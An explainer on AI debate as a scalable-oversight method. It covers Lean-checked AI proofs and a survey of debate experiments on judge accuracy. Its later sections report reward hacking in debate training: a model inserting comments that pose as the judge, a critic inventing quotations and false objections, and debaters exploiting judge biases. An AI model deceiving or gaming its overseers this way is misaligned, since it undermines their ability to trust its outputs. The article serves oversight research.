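VP is the class of formulas that a reasonably small circuit of additions and multiplications can compute, where "reasonably small" means that its size grows no faster than a fixed power of n. The determinant is in VP. VNP is a larger class that includes the permanent. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that Anthropic's proof puts the size of any circuit for the permanent of an n-by-n table at

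2^(Ω((log n)^(4/3)))

or more, where Ω allows for a constant factor. Leaving that factor out and taking logarithms to base 2, this equals n raised to the power (log n)^(1/3). The power is 3 when log n is 27 and 10 when log n is 1,000. It keeps growing, so no fixed power of n is ever enough. OpenAI's version has 5/4 in place of 4/3, which gives a slightly weaker bound but the same conclusion.

Anthropic's formal proof runs to roughly 73,000 lines, according to *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026). A debate over an argument that long would depend on Bob finding a bad line. Lean's kernel instead checks every step, so the proof's length doesn't hide errors. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, considers this a much higher standard than journals normally apply to mathematics.

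Lean's kernel doesn't test whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example with Fermat's Last Theorem, which is about positive whole numbers. Some short Lean code states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

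The kernel would reject any attempted proof of that false statement. A mistake that makes a theorem trivially true is more dangerous, because the kernel will accept the proof. For example, if somebody writes a theorem about even numbers and accidentally requires them to be odd as well, the theorem is true only because no number meets the conditions.

An expert can usually check a short statement by reading it, but some statements depend on many definitions. The company Axiom formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a famously long theorem, and its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions. According to Xena, the best evidence that those definitions are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem, since a wrong definition would probably have made it false. For VP ≠ VNP, Naru News noted two days after the release that only AI systems had compared the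 Lean text with the conjecture.

Differences between a paper and its Lean code can be harmless. OpenAI disproved the exponential-time hypothesis, a conjecture about how slowly any program must solve certain logic puzzles, and Fortnow mentions in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the Lean proof gave a slightly weaker bound than the paper. Other differences can mislead readers. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and for about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper proves a conjecture from 1960 about commutative algebra, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never said that the code covered more, but a reader who sees only "checked in Lean" could easily assume that it did.

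The kernel could also contain a bug, as it has before. Another recent AI proof is of the Riemann hypothesis. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that two independently written kernels accepted the full proof. One of them also confirmed that the main theorems matched a formal statement published elsewhere. Somebody still has to read that statement and agree that it expresses the Riemann hypothesis.

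That last question suits a debate quite well. The claim is short compared with the proof, and if Alice's version of Fermat's theorem is wrong, Bob can reply "try zero" and any judge can check him. But a debater can still mislead a judge by citing a correctly stated theorem, with a checked proof, in support of a conclusion that doesn't follow from it. For example, VP ≠ VNP doesn't settle P versus NP, because ordinary computers may have shortcuts that circuits of additions and multiplications lack.

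### What a short debate could borrow

Experiments and records settled the scientific disputes that did get settled. A survey company's reply damaged LaCour's paper more than any criticism of its reasoning could have. Debates can include similar checks when the judge can consult existing evidence, such as a document, a data file or a program to run. If the answer depends on an experiment nobody has done, a short debate can't replace that experiment, but the judge can at least decline to name a winner.

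Science also has many critics. If each reader of a paper independently has only a 1% chance of noticing an error, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 300 readers will notice it. OpenAI's October papers had a large and curious audience, and by mid-November the company had retracted three of them, none with Lean code, because of a sign error. An ordinary debate has one critic, often a copy of the author. Running the same debate against several opponents with different training is cheap compared with recruiting scientists, but the judge would then have to weigh several sets of objections, some of them mistaken.

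Time is harder to provide in AI debate. Broockman and Kalla noticed the problem with LaCour's survey only because they tried to run a similar one months later, and a debate that ends within hours leaves no time for that kind of chance discovery. Developers could train debaters on old disputes whose outcomes are now clear, such as the 274 claims that the SCORE researchers tested. Those outcomes might already be in the debaters' training data, so newer cases would make a better test. Developers could also keep records of debates and revisit the verdicts as evidence arrives. This would improve later training but wouldn't help anyone who had relied on the first answer.

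Stapel lost his career over lies he had told years earlier, whereas a liar caught in a single debate loses only that debate. Suppose an honest statement leaves a debater's score unchanged, a successful lie adds one point and an exposed lie subtracts a fixed penalty. If the opponent exposes 20% of lies, lying lowers the debater's score on average only when the penalty is above 4 points, and if the opponent exposes 2%, the penalty has to be above 49.

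Developers can set a penalty that high, but the judge will sometimes impose it on honest debaters. If the judge also wrongly convicts 2% of honest debaters, it penalizes them as often as liars, and no penalty makes honesty the better choice. In a zero-sum game, Bob also gains whatever Alice loses, so a 49-point penalty for lying would give him 49 points for persuading the judge that an honest Alice had lied.

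## What experiments with language debates show

Most AI debates measured in experiments look more like peer review than like a finished game of Go, and the results are best when the judge has something concrete to check. If debate worked like a finished game of Go, a judge who knew very little would do almost as well as one who knew a lot, and long debates would be more reliable than short ones because they would come closer to a final score. If it worked like peer review, critics would catch some errors but miss many, and the judge would often struggle to tell good criticism from bad.

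In most of these experiments, one debater has to defend the right answer and the other a wrong one, so the judge's accuracy is also the honest side's win rate. A rate above 50% means that the truth had an advantage with that judge, but not that the debate helped. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, the honest side won 79% of the time when Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge, but the same judge had picked the right answer 85% of the time before reading any arguments. The honest side won mostly because the judge already favoured the right answer, and the arguments, if anything, helped the liar.

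### Pixels, physics problems and the first text debates

The 2018 digit experiment was the closest to a board game. With six pixels, making the liar commit to one false digit raised the honest side's win rate from 74.4% to 88.9%. With four pixels, it raised the rate even more, from 59.7% to 85.2%. The classifier named only 48.2% of digits correctly from four random pixels.

The successful lies mostly involved a few digits. Irving and colleagues found that a liar could easily pass off a 4 as a 9 or a 5 as an 8, and they suspected that the rules were the cause. Debaters could reveal only the bright pixels that made up the digit, so an honest debater couldn't disprove an 8 by revealing a single dark pixel where an 8 would be bright.

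Irving and colleagues also played a version with people, in which two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog and argued about it in words before a judge who couldn't see it. Each debater could reveal one pixel per debate. Suppose Alice says a spot is the cat's green eye, and Bob says it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would continue above or below the spot, and they go on until they disagree about the colour of a single pixel. One pixel is enough because a debater who lies about a colour loses as soon as the opponent reveals it. Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie in this game, but they played it only informally.

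In the physics debates that Barnes and Christiano described in 2020, the judges couldn't solve the problems themselves and had no pixels to check claims against, as the judge in the digit game did. Dishonest debaters avoided questions about the weak points of their case and steered the exchange towards points that were hard to explain. Like the liar in the digit game who hadn't committed to a digit, they gained by not being held to a definite story. Stricter rules helped with this evasion, but not with obfuscated arguments. The project aimed to find better rules, so it is better evidence about liars' tactics than about how often honest debaters win.

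In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues tested whether written arguments help people answer reading-comprehension questions about long texts. People who knew a text wrote arguments for a right and a wrong answer, and judges who hadn't read all of it chose between them. According to *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, neither a one-turn version nor a two-turn version with counterarguments significantly improved the judges' accuracy. In the one-turn experiment, however, judges did better when they saw selected passages from the text.

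### Debates about a hidden story

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used the same kind of question but gave the judge a larger role. Judges could ask questions and decided when to end the debate. Two debaters read a science-fiction story of about 28,000 characters, and a judge who hadn't read it tried to decide which of two answers was right. Twelve of the 19 participants belonged to New York University's debate team. Each debater could write 750 characters per turn, up to 250 of them quoted from the story. The software highlighted genuine quotations so that the judge didn't have to rely on the debater's word that they were accurate.

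Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, where a single adviser was equally likely to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Debates were shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4 for consultancies, and judges in debates saw only 3.5% of the story.

Debaters and consultants both had verified quotations, so the quotations alone can't explain debate's ten-point gain. Consultants quoted slightly more per round than the two debaters together. But a dishonest consultant could leave out the passage that mattered, and dishonest consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time. The gain came from having an opponent who knew the story and could quote the missing passage as proof.

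When GPT-4 replaced the human advisers, the difference disappeared, with judges 78% accurate in debate and 80% in consultancy. GPT-4 often repeated quotations it had already used, and its arguments for wrong answers were unconvincing. When it argued alone, judges were right 87% of the time if it defended the wrong answer and 74% if it defended the right one. Consultancy with GPT-4 was therefore an easier baseline for judges than consultancy with a skilled human liar.

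Accuracy rates also hide judges' overconfidence. Michael and colleagues scored judges on the probability they gave to the right answer, minus a small penalty for each extra round. In human debates, the average judge scored better than someone who said "50–50" at the start and stopped. In the other three conditions, the average judge scored worse than that, despite being right 74–80% of the time.

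Khan and colleagues also used science-fiction stories with verified quotations, but their debaters were language models. Human judges were right 60% of the time with no help, 78% after consultancy and 88% after debate. GPT-4 Turbo was less accurate as a judge in all three conditions, at 48%, 54% and 76%, so the judge's own ability mattered.

Khan and colleagues then tested arguments and quotations separately. When debaters could argue but not verify quotations, lying was easier and the model judge became less accurate in both debate and consultancy. When debaters could only quote, the judge was more accurate than when it had both quotations and arguments, so the arguments in these debates helped the liar more than the honest debater.

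The honest debater's poor choice of quotations contributed to 67% of the human judges' mistakes. The debater had the whole story, but often failed to quote a short, checkable passage that would have proved the right answer or disproved the opponent's claim.

### When the judge can see the whole problem

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) tested whether debate also helps when the debaters have no hidden story to show the judge. It used nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three of the tasks, the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. In the other six, which covered subjects such as mathematics and logic, the judge saw everything the debaters saw, so the debaters' only advantage was greater ability.

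Debate beat consultancy with or without a hidden text, so that gain doesn't depend on verified quotations. But consultancy is easy to beat when half of the consultants have to defend a wrong answer. Results were mixed when debate was compared with the judge answering alone. On the text-only tasks without a hidden text, GPT-3.5 did somewhat better with debate, Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no clear difference, and Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did better alone. Most of the clear gains over answering alone came from the tasks with a hidden text, but judges did even better on those tasks when they could read the text themselves.

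The study also tested advisers who chose which answer to defend, as in the original debate game. A lone consultant convinced the judge about as often after picking a wrong answer as after picking a right one. With an opponent, the judge was much better at rejecting wrong choices and slightly worse at accepting right ones. For training, the gain probably outweighs the loss, because approving wrong answers teaches the system to repeat them.

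*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found clearer gains in 2026. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and the same model, acting as critic, said whether it agreed. A weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Debate beat consultancy for three of the five pairs of models, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that weights right and wrong solutions equally. For those three pairs, the judge's rate of accepting wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 points. On the programming problems, adding a second consultant didn't produce the same gain.

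The gains appeared only where the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In one of the two failed pairs, OpenAI's gpt-oss models, the judge without a critic had worked through the problem itself in 67–82% of its correct verdicts. With a critic, it did so in only 16–31%, and otherwise mostly summarised the testimony. An editor who relies on a reviewer's report without checking it takes the same risk.

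In this experiment, the external check was that the judge could run through a program or test a rule against a puzzle. Only the researchers had the answer key. The critic could agree with the proposed solution, so nobody had to lie. The result is good evidence that a critic can help a judge, but weak evidence on whether lying is hard.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) removes the contest and has two advisers work through their disagreement step by step. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as advisers, the weakest judges did 6.3 points better than with debate, while two stronger groups did 3.7 and 2.8 points worse. Weak judges may find an agreed explanation easier to follow than a dispute. But the method relies on the advisers wanting to find the truth, and two dishonest ones could agree on the same lie.

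Extra rounds of debate have mostly not helped. In the 2024 study, judges did no better after three rounds than after one. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, leaving out the rebuttals changed at most 6% of verdicts for the three successful pairs. Khan and colleagues found that model judges did best after one or two rounds, and that GPT-3.5 got worse with more. Another move in Go brings the players closer to a position anyone can score, but another round of argument often just gives the judge more to read. Human judges can stop too soon, though. In Michael and colleagues' debates, a quarter of the wrong verdicts came from judges who ended the debate after one round.

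### Judges who already have an opinion

Judges are unlikely to care which answer is right when the question is about a story they have never heard of. In 91% of the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the judge began between 45% and 55% sure of either answer. People are rarely so neutral about vaccines or immigration at the start, so debates on those topics leave more room for belief bias.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used people with strong opinions as judges of disputed factual claims, such as claims about COVID-19. Two copies of GPT-4o argued for three rounds, citing sources they had been given, and the judge could question either of them. Judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy, and the benefit was larger for people with mainstream beliefs than for sceptics. The citations gave judges something to check, though a real source can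 still be selective or irrelevant.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, from October 2026, used neither a hidden text nor verified quotations. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated facts about ten little-known scientific and technical developments, in turns of up to 100 words. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to begin with a false general belief about the topic, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. The share of human judges who chose the right answer to the specific question rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Consultancy didn't help; accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

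These percentages fit 38 and then 53 correct answers from 92 people. The improvement is statistically significant, but the final accuracy isn't clearly above 50%, since the uncertainty runs from about 47% to 67%. It also isn't clearly higher than the final accuracy after consultancy, where judges started out ten percentage points better. The evidence for a truth advantage looks stronger when these judges are combined with others who read a debate before a group discussion, because 61.3% of the combined group were right. Among judges who were at least 75% confident, 74% were right.

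| Study and judge | Verified quotations | Before or without advice | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, people judging human debaters | Yes | about 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, people judging GPT-4 debaters | Yes | about 50% | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues, people | Yes | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo | Yes | 48% | 54% | 76% |
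| *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate*, people | No | 41% | 49% (from 51%) | 58% |
| *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate*, Claude Sonnet 4 | No | 85% | 77% (from 84%) | 79% |
| *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate*, GPT-5.2 | No | 85% | not tested | 90% |

The people in the 2026 study finished with far lower scores than those in the story experiments, but they also started lower and many began with a mistaken belief, so the missing quotations may explain only part of the gap. Among the model judges, GPT-5.2 improved significantly, three other large commercial models showed no clear change, and the small open model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72% to 48%.

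The researchers also instructed some model judges to hold a false belief. Under this instruction, debate lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 13% to 8% and raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 4% to 20%. These results may reflect obedience more than belief bias. A model told to believe something can recognise a good argument against it and still answer as instructed, whereas a person who is wrong about supersonic aircraft is under no such instruction.

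### Whether more skill helps the truth

In the experiments of Khan and colleagues, judges, including human ones, were more accurate when the debaters were more skilled. The 2024 study of nine tasks only partly supports this. All five of its debaters were more persuasive when defending the right answer, but on tasks without a hidden text this advantage didn't clearly grow with skill. Debaters won more often when they wrote four arguments and submitted the most persuasive one, but this didn't make the judge noticeably more accurate.

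The debaters in these experiments were only instructed to argue and had not been trained on the judge's verdicts. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to debate, using the judge's verdicts. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdicts serve as the reward. Reward hacking means raising the reward by exploiting the judge's mistakes.

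The same model played both Alice, who solved a competition mathematics problem, and Bob, who criticised her solution. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then judged eight times whether Alice's final answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the rest. The researchers used the answer key to measure progress, but in the main experiments they withheld it from the judge and did not use it in training.

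When Alice trained without Bob, she learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained comments written as if they came from the judge or a critic. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. With Bob present, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without Bob, and then stayed close to its peak. Training directly on the answer key reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without Bob and training on the answer key. Staying near the peak may matter more than the two extra points, because without an answer key nobody knows when to stop training.

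Kenton and colleagues also looked for the cycles in which debaters forget how to catch lies. They played versions of Alice and Bob against opponents from slightly earlier or later in training and saw no clear cycling, though this test could have missed a slower cycle.

In early experiments without a word limit, Bob's criticisms grew longer and he won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues limited him to 150 words, which stopped this but left him less room to explain a subtle error. They think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains them.

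When the researchers weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning before it answered, Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution and falsely claimed that she had misread the problem. The judge often believed him, even though it could see both the problem and the solution. Letting Alice reply made the judge more reliable, one of the few cases where an extra round clearly helped. However, her replies used capital letters and accusations as well as mathematics.

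Another experiment comes close to measuring the refutation asymmetry. Kenton and colleagues trained Bob with the answer key in two ways. He became good at judging solutions when they rewarded him for judging correctly himself, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for getting the judge to reach the true verdict. Refuting a lie requires convincing the judge, and knowing the truth was only a small part of what Bob needed to do that.

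Debate training therefore improved Alice's answers even though Bob often bluffed and found it hard to convince the judge of the truth. This is evidence that debate can be useful before anyone has shown that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, in which training also made solutions more accurate but the critic increasingly exploited the judge with false objections. Both projects used mathematics, where a judge can redo some of the steps. Nobody knows yet whether training would work as well on questions about policy or personal advice.

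### Short lies and long refutations

In 2013 the Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini remarked that refuting nonsense takes about ten times as much energy as producing it. If that holds in AI debate, the refutation asymmetry favors the liar. A word limit makes the problem worse. Suppose each debater has 150 words, a false claim takes 10 words and a full refutation takes 100. A liar can make 15 false claims, and the opponent has room to fully refute only one.

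The reply is that refuting one claim should be enough, so the honest debater can choose the weakest of the 15 and ignore the rest. If each false claim has a 20% chance of being refutable in a few words, the chance that at least one of the 15 is refutable that way is about 96%, so making many false claims hurts the liar. But a liar who makes only one false claim still has an 80% chance that no short refutation exists, so the reply doesn't work against a single well-chosen lie.

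Verified quotations shorten many refutations. If a debater says that a character never left the ship, the opponent can quote the sentence in which she does. This may be why Michael and colleagues' debates were shorter than the consultancies, although Brandolini's remark implies they should be longer. Showing that a drug study used the wrong comparison group would take much longer, and the judge might first need to learn some statistics.

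The judge also has to accept that one exposed lie decides the debate. Irving and colleagues worry that if Bob makes a moving point and a weaker one, and Alice shows that the weaker one is misleading, the judge may still believe the moving one. Arguments that combine many pieces of uncertain evidence are also difficult, because they can still hold without one of those pieces. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it.

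Punishing every exposed falsehood can also hurt the honest side. Michael and colleagues didn't tell their judges to do this, because honest debaters make mistakes. The judges still mostly turned against anyone they caught in an obvious lie. In 8% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had said something false and the opponent had exposed it.

Eli Tyre, who writes about AI risk on the forum LessWrong, has compared AI debate with public discourse, where false claims often do well although anyone is free to refute them. Debate removes some of the reasons they succeed, because the judge reads both sides and the opponent's whole job is to refute the claim. But the judge may still enjoy a simple false story more than a complicated true one.

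Tyre also compares debate to a market with biased buyers. If buyers wrongly believe that a sweeter cereal is healthier, the sweeter cereal sells. Debaters compete for verdicts in the same way, so better debaters might only get better at appealing to the judge's mistakes. Bob's long criticisms are a clear example. But a rival seller can also profit by correcting a buyer's mistake, if the correction is convincing. Human judges in the 2026 study moved towards the truth on average, even though many began with a false belief.

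Language models have biases of their own as judges. GPT-4 Turbo favoured longer arguments, and in experiments by Khan and colleagues it sometimes accepted unverified quotations despite instructions not to. Some judges changed their verdict when the two answers swapped places, and GPT-4 Turbo was sometimes more than 98% confident in both verdicts. Researchers can balance the order of the answers and limit the length of the arguments, but a debater in training can discover biases that the researchers don't know about.

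Irving and colleagues suggested in 2018 that the majority verdict of several judges might be less biased than the verdict of one. This has worked fairly well with people. In the debates of Khan and colleagues, combining up to six human verdicts raised accuracy from 88% to between 95% and 98%, depending on the method. In the 2026 study, simple votes by groups of people were correct 43% of the time before the debate and 63% after it. But voting can't remove a bias that most of the judges share, and it brought no significant gain when all the judges were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.

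When those copies discussed their answers in panels of three, a judge who alone held the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, while a judge who alone held the wrong answer corrected it only 18% of the time. In panels of different models, those figures were 19% and 26%. The researchers suggest that the result for the copies could challenge the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But these judges were sharing opinions and had nothing to gain by winning, so the result is better evidence of conformity among identical judges than of what a trained liar could get away with.
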